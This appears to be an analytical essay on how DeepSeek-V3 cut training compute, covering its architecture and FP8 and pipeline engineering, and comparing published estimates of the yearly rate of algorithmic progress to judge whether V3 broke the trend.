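In tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert under an auxiliary loss received 72% and 52% more tokens than average, respectively. The bias rule cut both figures to 4%. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* repeats the comparison with a 229-billion-parameter model trained on 578 billion tokens. In that test, the bias rule reduced prediction error from 0.656 to 0.652 bits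 per byte. Scores rose from 40.2 to 46.3 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 70.7 to 74.5 on school mathematics, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU.

The gain may not have come from removing the auxiliary loss. The same technical report describes an auxiliary loss that balances experts over a whole batch of text instead of within each passage. It matched the bias rule, with both reaching a loss of 2.253 at 1 billion parameters and 2.080 at 3 billion, against 2.258 and 2.085 for the passage-level penalty. Balancing over a batch lets an expert specialise, for instance by taking most of the tokens in a passage of code and few in a passage of prose. V3 itself keeps a tiny passage-level auxiliary loss to prevent extreme cases. The bias rule also hasn't displaced the older method. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still describes the auxiliary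 loss as a standard remedy and the bias rule as an alternative.

### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) addresses a memory bottleneck that arises when a model generates text. For each token, the attention step computes a query, a key and a value. The model compares a new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to decide how much each one matters, then combines their values accordingly. To avoid recomputing old keys and values for every new token, the system stores them in a KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

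MLA stores a compressed version instead. The model multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers, h, by a learned matrix that shrinks them to 512:

c = W_down × h

When it needs the keys and values, it expands c again with two more learned matrices:

keys = W_K × c, values = W_V × c

Only c goes into the cache, together with 64 numbers that record the token's position. That makes 576 numbers per token in each layer.

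V3's published design has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Standard attention would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Over 61 layers, at two bytes a number, that is about 4 megabytes per token, compared with 70 kilobytes with MLA. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, MLA shrinks the cache from about 512 gigabytes, far more than one H800 can hold, to 9 gigabytes.

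That is a saving of 98%, though the percentage depends on the dimensions one assumes, and Patel and colleagues give 93.3%. Both figures are relative to standard attention, but by 2024 competitors such as Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models had several heads share one set of keys and values. Zhao and colleagues count 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Qwen2.5 72B, so V3's cache is about a seventh the size of the first and a fifth the size of the second.

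None of this explains much of the low training cost. In pretraining the model processes all the tokens of a passage together, so there is no growing cache to shrink. MLA also hardly changes the number of operations. V3's attention step has about 187 million parameters per layer, compared with about 206 million for ordinary attention of the usual width for a model this size. MLA does help training a little by compressing the queries too, which reduces the intermediate results that the chips must hold. MLA matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes huge numbers of answers, but that is a small part of V3's training cost.

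The V3 researchers published no ablation of MLA. They rely on its use in DeepSeek-V2, where DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024. Patel and colleagues write that MLA then caught the attention of many leading US laboratories.

### Multi-token prediction

Besides the next token at each position in a text, V3 learned to predict the one after that. An extra module, a single layer on top of the main model, takes the main model's internal representation at a position, combines it with the actual next token, and predicts the token that follows. The quantity that training minimises becomes

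L = L_next + λ × L_second

where L_next and L_second are the errors on the two predictions. DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. Each passage then carries more training signal, at the cost of one extra layer on top of 61, or about 2% more work.

Gloeckle and colleagues published multi-token prediction at a machine learning conference in July 2024, and DeepSeek's researchers say they took the idea from that paper. Gloeckle's version predicts the extra tokens independently, while V3's module takes the first token as input when it predicts the second.

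DeepSeek tested the method on two model sizes, with the same data in each pair and the extra module removed before testing.

| Test | 16B without | 16B with | 229B without | 229B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |

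The models with the extra module were no better at predicting text but did better on most tests, especially in programming. It is hard to tell how much of this is noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a nine-point rise means about 15 more solved, and the table compares single training runs. If the gain is real, the module raises ability for almost no extra compute, which counts as algorithmic progress even though it barely affects the pretraining loss.

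The same module speeds up the finished model by predicting a second token, which the main model checks on its next step. According to the technical report, 85% to 90% of these predictions are right, which lets V3 generate 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues add that this shortens the wait for each user but slightly reduces the total number of tokens a server can produce.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

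Most developers trained in BF16, a 16-bit format, while DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. FP8 halves the memory these multiplications need and, in theory, doubles their speed. It reduces GPU-hours but not the number of operations, so it is not algorithmic progress by the definition used here.

An 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit one. Before converting a set of numbers, the software multiplies them all by a scaling factor so that the largest just fits. If one number is a thousand times larger than the rest, the rest get rounded crudely, many of them to zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by giving each group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters its own scaling factor.

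Another problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products. In an early test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also runs the steps most sensitive to rounding, including attention, the router and the final output, at higher precision.

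With these measures, the loss in DeepSeek's trial runs stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 baseline. That penalty is less than half the improvement from load balancing in the comparison at 229 billion parameters. The fine grouping was essential. When the researchers tried the simpler approach of also scaling the training signals passed back through the layers in 128-by-128 blocks, training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down.

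Sources disagree about how new DeepSeek's use of FP8 training was. Several teams had proposed 8-bit training formats by 2022, Nvidia had supported FP8 training in its own software for some time, and *FP8-LM* had applied it to language models in 2023. DeepSeek claims only to be the first to validate it on an extremely large model, and Zhao and colleagues narrow this to the first large open model. Patel and colleagues say that leading US laboratories had been training in FP8 "for some time", but they offer no evidence, and the laboratories publish too little about their methods for outsiders to check. These claims are compatible, since DeepSeek could be the first company to show publicly how to train in FP8 at this scale even if its American competitors had been doing it privately.

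It is also unclear how much time FP8 saved. DeepSeek's researchers give only the theoretical doubling in speed. V3's chips ran at 38.9% of their 16-bit maximum, which a well-run 16-bit job could in principle match. Some of the benefit came from reduced traffic between chips, since sending data to the experts in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size.

### DualPipe and the four-node limit

That traffic comes from the MoE design, because the 64 chips that hold a layer's experts sit in 8 different servers, or nodes. The researchers found that communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half of the run moving data.

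DualPipe, the scheduling method that DeepSeek built to avoid this, extends an established technique, pipeline parallelism. The model has too many layers for one group of chips, so DeepSeek divided them among 16 groups, which pass the work along like an assembly line. Each batch of text goes forward through the groups and then backward. If batches entered at one end only, the later groups would have nothing to do at the start of each step. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends, so each group always has a forward task for one batch and a backward task for another. While the chips compute for one batch, they send and receive data for the other. The researchers report that nearly all of the communication overlaps with computation in this way. When the two take equal time, overlapping them could at best halve the running time.

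DeepSeek also credits DualPipe with reducing idle time at the start and end of each step, but the formulas in the technical report suggest that others had already achieved most of this. With 16 groups, the older standard schedule leaves 45 units of time idle, the "zero bubble" schedule that Qi and colleagues published in 2023 leaves 15, and DualPipe leaves 14. These figures assume that communication takes no time, that a forward task takes one unit and a backward task two, and that the scheduler can postpone half of each backward task. DualPipe mainly adds the overlap between computing and communicating, which matters far more for an MoE model than for a dense one. In exchange, it has to keep two copies of the parameters, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handle communication and do no training arithmetic.

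The limit of four nodes per token reduces traffic between nodes. Links inside a node carried about 160 gigabytes a second and links between nodes about 50, a gap that the export rules had narrowed by slowing the H800's internal links. A token whose 8 experts sit on 8 different nodes would have to cross the slow network 8 times. DeepSeek's router first picks at most four nodes, those whose two best experts have the highest combined scores, and then chooses the 8 experts from those nodes. The token crosses the slow network at most four times, and the fast links inside each node pass it on to the right chips. If the experts were scattered at random, a token would need about 5.3 nodes on average, so the limit cuts typical traffic by about a quarter and the worst case by half.

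Restricting the router could make the model worse, since the best 8 experts may be spread across more than four nodes. Zhao and colleagues say they tested how restricted routing, FP8 and MLA each affected accuracy, but they report a number only for FP8. DeepSeek-V2 already had a similar limit on how many devices each token could be sent to.

### What was public before V3

The table gives the main saving from each technique, the best available measure of its size, and the date when somebody first published it.

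| Technique | What it mainly saves | Size of the saving | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE with small and shared experts | Operations | 2.5x against a dense model at 16 billion parameters; about 1.35x against GShard at 2 billion | January 2024 (MoE itself 1991) |
| Load balancing by a bias | Operations, a little; idle chips | 0.6% better text prediction | August 2024 |
| Latent attention | Memory when serving | Cache 7 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B's | May 2024 |
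| Multi-token prediction | Operations, through better scores; serving time | No change in text prediction; output 1.8 times faster | 2024, by Gloeckle and colleagues |
| FP8 training | GPU-hours and memory | At most 2x in theory | Formats by 2022; this scale December 2024 |
| DualPipe | GPU-hours | At most 2x in theory | December 2024 (zero bubble 2023) |
| Four-node limit | GPU-hours | Up to half the traffic between nodes | December 2024 (per-device limit May 2024) |

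The MoE design, which saves the most operations, had been public for eleven months when V3 came out in December 2024. DeepSeek-V2 had combined it with latent attention that May, in a model with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active per token. V2 also used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later applied to R1. Anyone who read the V2 paper could have predicted V3's general design, which was the same but nearly three times as large. The techniques V3 added were mostly ways to train such a model on DeepSeek's chips without losing the savings to network traffic.

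### One leap or many steps?

A comparison with Meta suggests that DeepSeek's engineering on the chips only brought V3's training to about the same speed per GPU as Llama 3.1 405B's. Dividing operations by GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second for each H100 that trained Llama and about 340 trillion for each H800 in V3's pretraining. Patel and colleagues say the two chips have the same computing power. DeepSeek had slower links than Meta and an MoE model, which needs much more communication than Meta's dense one, and it used FP8, DualPipe and the four-node limit to make up for both. Without that work, V3 would have lost much of the theoretical advantage of its MoE design, but the elevenfold gap in operations explains almost all of the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours.

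DeepSeek's controlled tests explain only part of the gap in operations. In those tests, the MoE design gave a multiplier of 2.5x at 16 billion parameters and 3.5x to 5.5x at 145 billion, which leaves a factor of two or three for everything else. Load balancing accounts for little of it. In the experiments with small models, 35% more compute lowered GShard's loss by 3%. At that rate, the 0.6% improvement from load balancing is worth about 6% of compute, though probably more in a large model, where the same improvement takes more compute. Multi-token prediction may contribute a similar or larger gain. The MoE advantage may also have kept growing between 145 and 671 billion parameters, but nobody has tested this.

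The training text probably also matters. DeepSeek's researchers raised the share of mathematics and code in V3's pretraining data compared with V2's and filtered out more duplicates, but they published no ablation of these changes. Qwen2.5 72B shows how much a different training recipe can do without MoE. Alibaba trained this dense model on 18 trillion tokens at 394 billion operations each, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in total, a fifth of Llama's compute. In DeepSeek's tests of models before any post-training, Qwen still beat Llama on MMLU (85.0 to 84.4) and on a mathematics test (54.4 to 49.0), but it was much worse at predicting text and at trivia. V3 beat Qwen on most tests with about half of Qwen's compute. V3 therefore looks like an elevenfold jump in efficiency over Llama, but only a little more than a twofold jump over Qwen, the most efficient dense model in DeepSeek's comparison.

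The evidence therefore favours an accumulation of gains over a single leap. The MoE design gave by far the largest gain and is also the oldest of the techniques. The other gains resemble the small multipliers that Amodei says companies often find. Their exact sizes are uncertain because DeepSeek tested the techniques one at a time, on models no larger than about 230 billion parameters, and techniques that each help alone may help less together.

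## How fast was training already getting cheaper?

Researchers had been measuring algorithmic progress for years before DeepSeek released V3. They usually express it as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. Published estimates range from under 2x to about 60x, so how surprising a cheaply trained model looks depends largely on which estimate is used.

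### Turning models into a yearly rate

The simplest method starts from a fixed level of ability, such as a score on a benchmark. The researcher finds the first model that reached it, then looks for later models that reached it with less compute. If the first model took C_old operations and the cheapest one t years later took C_new, then

yearly rate = (C_old / C_new)^(1/t)

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt later open-source models to measure how much less compute it took to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition model of 2012. They found, as Ho and colleagues report, that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is 44^(1/7), or about 1.7x, a year.

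With more than two models, the researcher plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line. The fit includes only models that used less compute than any earlier one, because a later model that used more doesn't show the least compute needed. If the fitted compute falls by a factor of ten each year, the rate is 10x per year.

The method breaks down when the models come out close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. With t equal to one twelfth of a year, the formula gives 5¹², or about a 240-million-fold improvement per year. Methods didn't improve that fast; xAI had used far more compute than it needed to.

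Other researchers assume a formula that links ability, compute and date, then fit it to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the formula.

### About 3x a year for pretraining

The standard estimate when V3 came out was the one that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores for predicting text, mostly from Wikipedia. They then took the scaling law for loss and assumed that each parameter and each training token becomes more effective at a steady rate:

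N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the rates of improvement estimated by the fit. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add. For example, if the effectiveness of parameters doubled every 24 months and that of data every 12 months, the compute needed to reach the same loss would halve every 8 months.

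The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually round to 3x. The ten best of about 90 variants of the formula gave a similar central figure, 7.8 months. Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace at various dates between 2016 and 2020. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but had too little data to rule out a modest one.

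The estimate has weaknesses that its makers acknowledge. It can't separate better training text from better use of the same text, and it covers only pretraining. It implies that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of that size. In a review of the whole literature for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho used updated data to put the interval at 1.5x to 64x. He also accepted researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate much lower.

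### Amodei's two numbers

Amodei gave a rate of 1.68x a year in his essay and credited it to a paper his team published in 2020. The paper is almost certainly the AlexNet study, since he, Hernandez and Brown all worked at OpenAI at the time and 1.68x is close to the rate calculated above. If so, the rate is for image recognition, not language models.

He thought the rate had probably risen a lot since then, and noted that 1.68x excludes gains from hardware and efficiency. He showed no calculation for his guess of about 4x in early 2025. Because his curve is in dollars, the figure appears to include cheaper chips and software that keeps chips busier, as well as better methods. Chips deliver about 30% more operations per dollar each year, according to an Epoch AI figure that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Dividing 4 by 1.3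 to remove that gain leaves about 3.1x, which is close to the 2024 estimate. This agreement is weak evidence because the 4x figure is a guess.

### Estimates from prices and benchmarks

Three estimates from late 2025 used newer models. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), measured the cost of running models. It multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 onwards by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of a whole test, then fitted a trend with the score held constant. For the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year.

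Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the analysis covered only open models. Any company can host these, so sellers can't charge much above cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices then left about 3x a year for algorithms. The rate varied widely around that average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price of the highest scores fell 31x a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7x.

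The *Rosetta Stone* paper returned to training compute but replaced text prediction with benchmarks. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number that sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

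They then split ability into a part that comes from compute and a part that comes from better methods and data:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of training operations and k is how much ability rises with compute. To measure k without interference from better methods, they used families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average was 0.168. For the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the rate is

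e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6x a year

The result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x. The researchers put the full range at 1x to 50x. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

The estimate also changes with how the same data are analyzed. Estimating k from all the models at once gives 2.7x, though this approach tends to count gains from better methods as gains from compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20x. Fitting a line through the models that used the least compute at each level of ability gives 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x.

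### MIRI's 16x to 60x

The highest estimate came from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that reached at least that score with less compute than any earlier model.

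The median line falls 16x a year. An average using weights Scher chose gives 57x, which the title rounds up. His overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

The 57x figure depends heavily on one line, the one for a score of 45, where compute fell at a rate of 30,000x a year over less than seven months, starting with xAI's Grok 3. Without that line, Scher's weights give about 25x, so the median is the better summary.

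Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests. It took 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model. By the formula above, that is a reduction of about 46x a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index.

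One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look like rapid progress. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16x, the weighted average fell to 44x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Scher also pointed out that the data leaves out proprietary models whose compute nobody can estimate well. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have reached Grok 3's level first, and plausibly with less compute, so the trend line would have started lower and fallen less steeply. The critic agreed that this was a weakness but expected such gaps to usually make the estimate too low.

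Another objection was that a method is unreliable if its trend lines range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any exact number, which is why his own interval was so wide. But he thought the results still ruled out his earlier belief in 3x a year. That rate was for pretraining alone, and he thought he should never have applied it to all of training.

Critics also said that later models look better on benchmarks than they are, because developers tune models to well-known tests and test questions leak into training text over time. Scher called these important limitations. He was less willing to discount reasoning training, which he compared to the switch to the transformer, another better method that later models had. But he accepted that reasoning models are cheaper to train partly because they use more compute when they answer. He thought this mattered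 little because a single task usually costs little, while his critic thought it mattered for the tasks businesses would pay for.

The two sides ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress and forecast that the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

### Why the estimates differ

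| Estimate | Models from | Measure of ability | Measure of cost | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 paper cited by Amodei | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | Training operations | 1.68x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | Pretraining operations | About 3x |
| Amodei (January 2025) | No dataset | General ability | Dollars, probably | About 4x |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2024–2025 | Three benchmarks | Price of running the model, less the fall in hardware prices | About 3x |
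| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks | Training operations | About 6x (1x–50x) |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025 | Ten benchmarks | Training operations | 16x–60x |

The largest difference is between catch-up and frontier progress, which needn't happen at the same rate. Catch-up progress is easy to observe, because researchers only have to wait until somebody matches an old result with less compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well an old method would have performed with today's compute, usually by training small models with that method and extrapolating.

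Catch-up is probably faster because a follower knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation doesn't help it reach new abilities in the same way.

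This is also why researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main 2025 estimate because they wanted to measure how a model's ability relates to its own training run. Scher thought they belonged in a measure of catch-up, since followers will copy existing models whenever they can. Including distilled models lowered the 2025 estimate only from about 6x to 5x.

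The measure of ability matters nearly as much. Training a chat model to follow instructions or reason through problems can raise its benchmark scores by many points while barely changing how well it predicts text. By one Epoch AI estimate, the first reasoning models improved on tests such as GPQA and MATH by about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. A tenfold gain within a two-year window multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2. That alone would turn a 3x annual trend into roughly 10x, so the 2024 estimate and the later benchmark estimates may not conflict.

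Better data raises all of these rates, but by different amounts. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to examples written by experts or other models, often aimed at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test. Anson Ho thinks that most of the measured progress may come from data, and that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a slightly misleading name. His 2024 estimate would capture only the improvements in data that help a model predict ordinary text.

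The price of using a model is a poor guide to the compute needed to train it. A method such as DeepSeek's latent attention makes a model cheaper to run but hardly changes the number of operations needed to train it. A company can also spend more on training a small model so that it is cheap to use. The 3x from *The Price of Progress* therefore matches the 2024 figure partly by coincidence.

### Byrnes's objection to the headline rates

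Byrnes thinks that neither the 2024 estimate nor Amodei's 4x shows a steady stream of better algorithms. He relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (the leading language models before transformers) to transformers, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, which shows that the benefits of different improvements can overlap.

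The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew as the models got larger. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers gave a 352x gain, and a later correction to the balance between parameters and training text gave another 3.7x. The other improvements counted gave 2.6x. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The two large changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

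Byrnes imagines that developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the 2024 estimate's method would record about 40% progress a year, even though nobody had invented anything after 2018. By his rough count, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 total less than 10x, or about 30% a year.

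Byrnes suspects Amodei of counting some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% until engineers fix the network problems and bring it back to 60%. Calling that repair a 1.5x algorithmic gain, as well as counting the extra chips, counts the same growth in computing twice. Utilisation gains are also limited, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes points out that 4x a year over the roughly seven years Amodei has worked on transformers would come to 16,000x, which he finds absurd.

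That calculation is unfair to Amodei, who wrote that the rate had risen. If it climbed steadily from 1.68x in 2020 to 4x in 2025, the gain over those five years would be about 120x. This reading fits Amodei's words better, though Byrnes considered and rejected it.

Byrnes's most useful check is nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from faster software and 8x from better data. Only the methods and data reduce the number of operations needed for a given result, and together they would account for 40x over seven years, or 1.7x a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and didn't check the split in detail, so his estimate shows only that a slow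 rate is possible.

The low estimates are also open to doubt. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran their tests with at most about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to runs more than ten thousand times larger. They did no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning. Anson Ho takes their argument seriously and says his own higher estimate looks odd over a long period. At 10x a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and V3 would imply a roughly millionfold gain, which is hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He still estimates about 10x a year for recent years, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

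### The right rate for V3

Byrnes's argument is mainly about where the gains came from. Judging V3 depends on how much compute a developer in late 2024 should have needed to match an existing model, regardless of whether the savings came from new inventions, better data or old ideas that help more at larger scale.

V3 mostly caught up with existing American models, so it should be judged against how quickly the number of operations needed to reach a given benchmark score was already falling. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x is a cautious minimum because it leaves out training after pretraining. Amodei's 4x is better suited to comparing dollar costs than operations.

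MIRI's median of 16x is probably too high for V3, because many of the later models in the data are reasoning models and V3 is not. Three of the lines also begin around the release dates of V3 and R1, one on 24 December 2024 and two on 20 January 2025, so they seem to reflect how quickly others undercut DeepSeek rather than the reverse.

The line for a score of 20 is a better guide, because it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and runs for 28 months through eight models that each set a new low. It falls 8.6x a year, and the direct method in the *Rosetta Stone* paper gives a median of 10x. Both estimates include some models released after V3, and reasoning models may have raised them. The catch-up rate to expect of V3 was therefore probably nearer 10x than 3x, but it could have been several times higher or lower.

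The people who judged V3 in January 2025 had Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year and Amodei's of 1.68x and 4x. The higher estimates came out eleven months later. Over 18 months, the compute needed to match a given model would fall about fivefold at 3x a year and about thirtyfold at 10x. A model that matched an 18-month-old rival with a tenth of the compute would therefore have looked like a break from the trend at the lower rate, and slightly behind it at the higher one.

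## Was V3 ahead of the trend, on it or behind it?

### The case for a break

The people who called V3 a break from the trend were mostly reacting to its small training budget. On 26 December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model "on a joke of a budget" of 2,048 GPUs for two months (quoted in Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*). In the rest of the post, which Willison quotes, Karpathy said that people expected this level of ability to need a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs, and that companies were now building clusters of around 100,000. He added that V3 looked stronger than Llama 3.1 405B despite using about 11 times less compute.

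He made this conditional on the model also passing "vibe checks", the informal tests that users run themselves, and he had done only a few.

A month later, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compared R1 to Sputnik, the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into space in 1957 (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). In another post, quoted by The Tribune, he called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen. His firm's essay *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* argues that the Sputnik analogy "probably understates the significance" of the release. According to the essay, physics and the supply of materials limit rockets, but only imagination limits software, so small teams can achieve a great deal.

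Some journalists went further. Hetzner inferred that AI models might not need tens of thousands of the latest chips. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) argues that DeepSeek seems to have "collapsed" an assumption it attributes to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that only massive computing power can lead to human-level AI. The same article quotes Karpathy, who made the best-known remark about V3's budget, disagreeing. He wrote that he would never bet against compute in the long run, because developers need it for experiments as well as for final training runs.

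Sputnik surprised Americans because the Soviet Union had launched it, not because of its price. Andreessen's comparison therefore supports a claim about China's standing in AI, which Amodei accepts, but not the claim that training costs had fallen faster than before. Of these arguments, only Karpathy's included a number that anyone could check against the trend, the factor of 11 between V3 and Llama.

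### Amodei's on-trend calculation

Amodei answered on 29 January 2025 with a calculation that used his own company's model as the benchmark. His argument has three steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were most of a year old, so in the ordinary course of events somebody should by now be able to train an equally good model for a third or a quarter of the price.
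2. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put it about 2x behind on the scaling curve, meaning that the American companies could have reached V3's level with half the compute they actually used. He thought 2x was generous to DeepSeek.
3. Multiplying the two factors gives a model about 8x cheaper, which would be "totally normal".

As a formula, this is

expected saving = r^t × q

where r is the yearly fall in cost, t the time between the two models in years, and q the factor by which the older model is ahead. With r = 4, a saving of 3x to 4x corresponds to a gap of nine and a half to twelve months. Doubling it gives 6x to 8x, and Amodei took the top of that range.

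His own dates suggest a shorter gap. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay, and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. That puts 7 to 10 months between the two training runs, which matches his description elsewhere in the essay of the American models as 7 to 10 months older. Over that time, a fourfold yearly fall in cost gives an expected saving of only 2.2x to 3.2x, or 4.5x to 6.3x after the quality adjustment.

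The difference matters because it changes how much Sonnet could have cost for V3, at $5.6 million, to be on trend. The limit is about $45 million if 8x is the normal saving, and between $25 million and $35 million with the shorter gap. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", which could be above or below the limit. In a ChinaTalk interview, he described the older models as half a year to a year old, and half a year would lower the limit to about $22 million.

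The 2x quality gap is a judgement too, but the hypothetical curve in Amodei's essay gives some sense of its size. On that curve, a model that costs ten times as much to train solves another 20% of a set of coding tasks, so one that costs twice as much solves another 6%. V3 trailed Sonnet by about 9 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 6 on GPQA Diamond, which would correspond to 2.8x and 2x differences in training cost on such a curve. Real benchmarks may not follow it, and V3 beat Sonnet on many others.

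Amodei also compared prices. Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, was better on almost every benchmark and cost about a tenth as much to use, a fall of about 6.3x a year. He regarded this as steeper than the fall from Sonnet to V3. But by the same measure, the fall from Sonnet to V3 was faster. Willison lists output tokens at $15 per million for Sonnet and $1.10 for V3, a 14-fold difference only six months after Sonnet's release, though V3 was a weaker model.

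Prices also depend on profit margins, and Ege Erdil thought DeepSeek was charging little more for its models than it cost to run them. So the price comparison can't show whether training had become unusually cheap, and it doesn't support Amodei's argument.

### Epoch AI's verdicts

In an essay published in the weeks after R1's release, Epoch AI acknowledged that DeepSeek had matched or beaten Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, but argued that this "should not be viewed as highly unusual". It pointed to the long record of algorithmic progress, at about 3x a year for pretraining and faster if one counts improvements to later stages of training.

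V3 can be on trend only if Llama used an unusually large amount of compute for its date, which the essay does not argue. At 3x a year, algorithmic progress should have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 in the five months between Llama and V3. An 11-fold reduction would take about 26 months at that rate, and a little over a year even at 10x a year.

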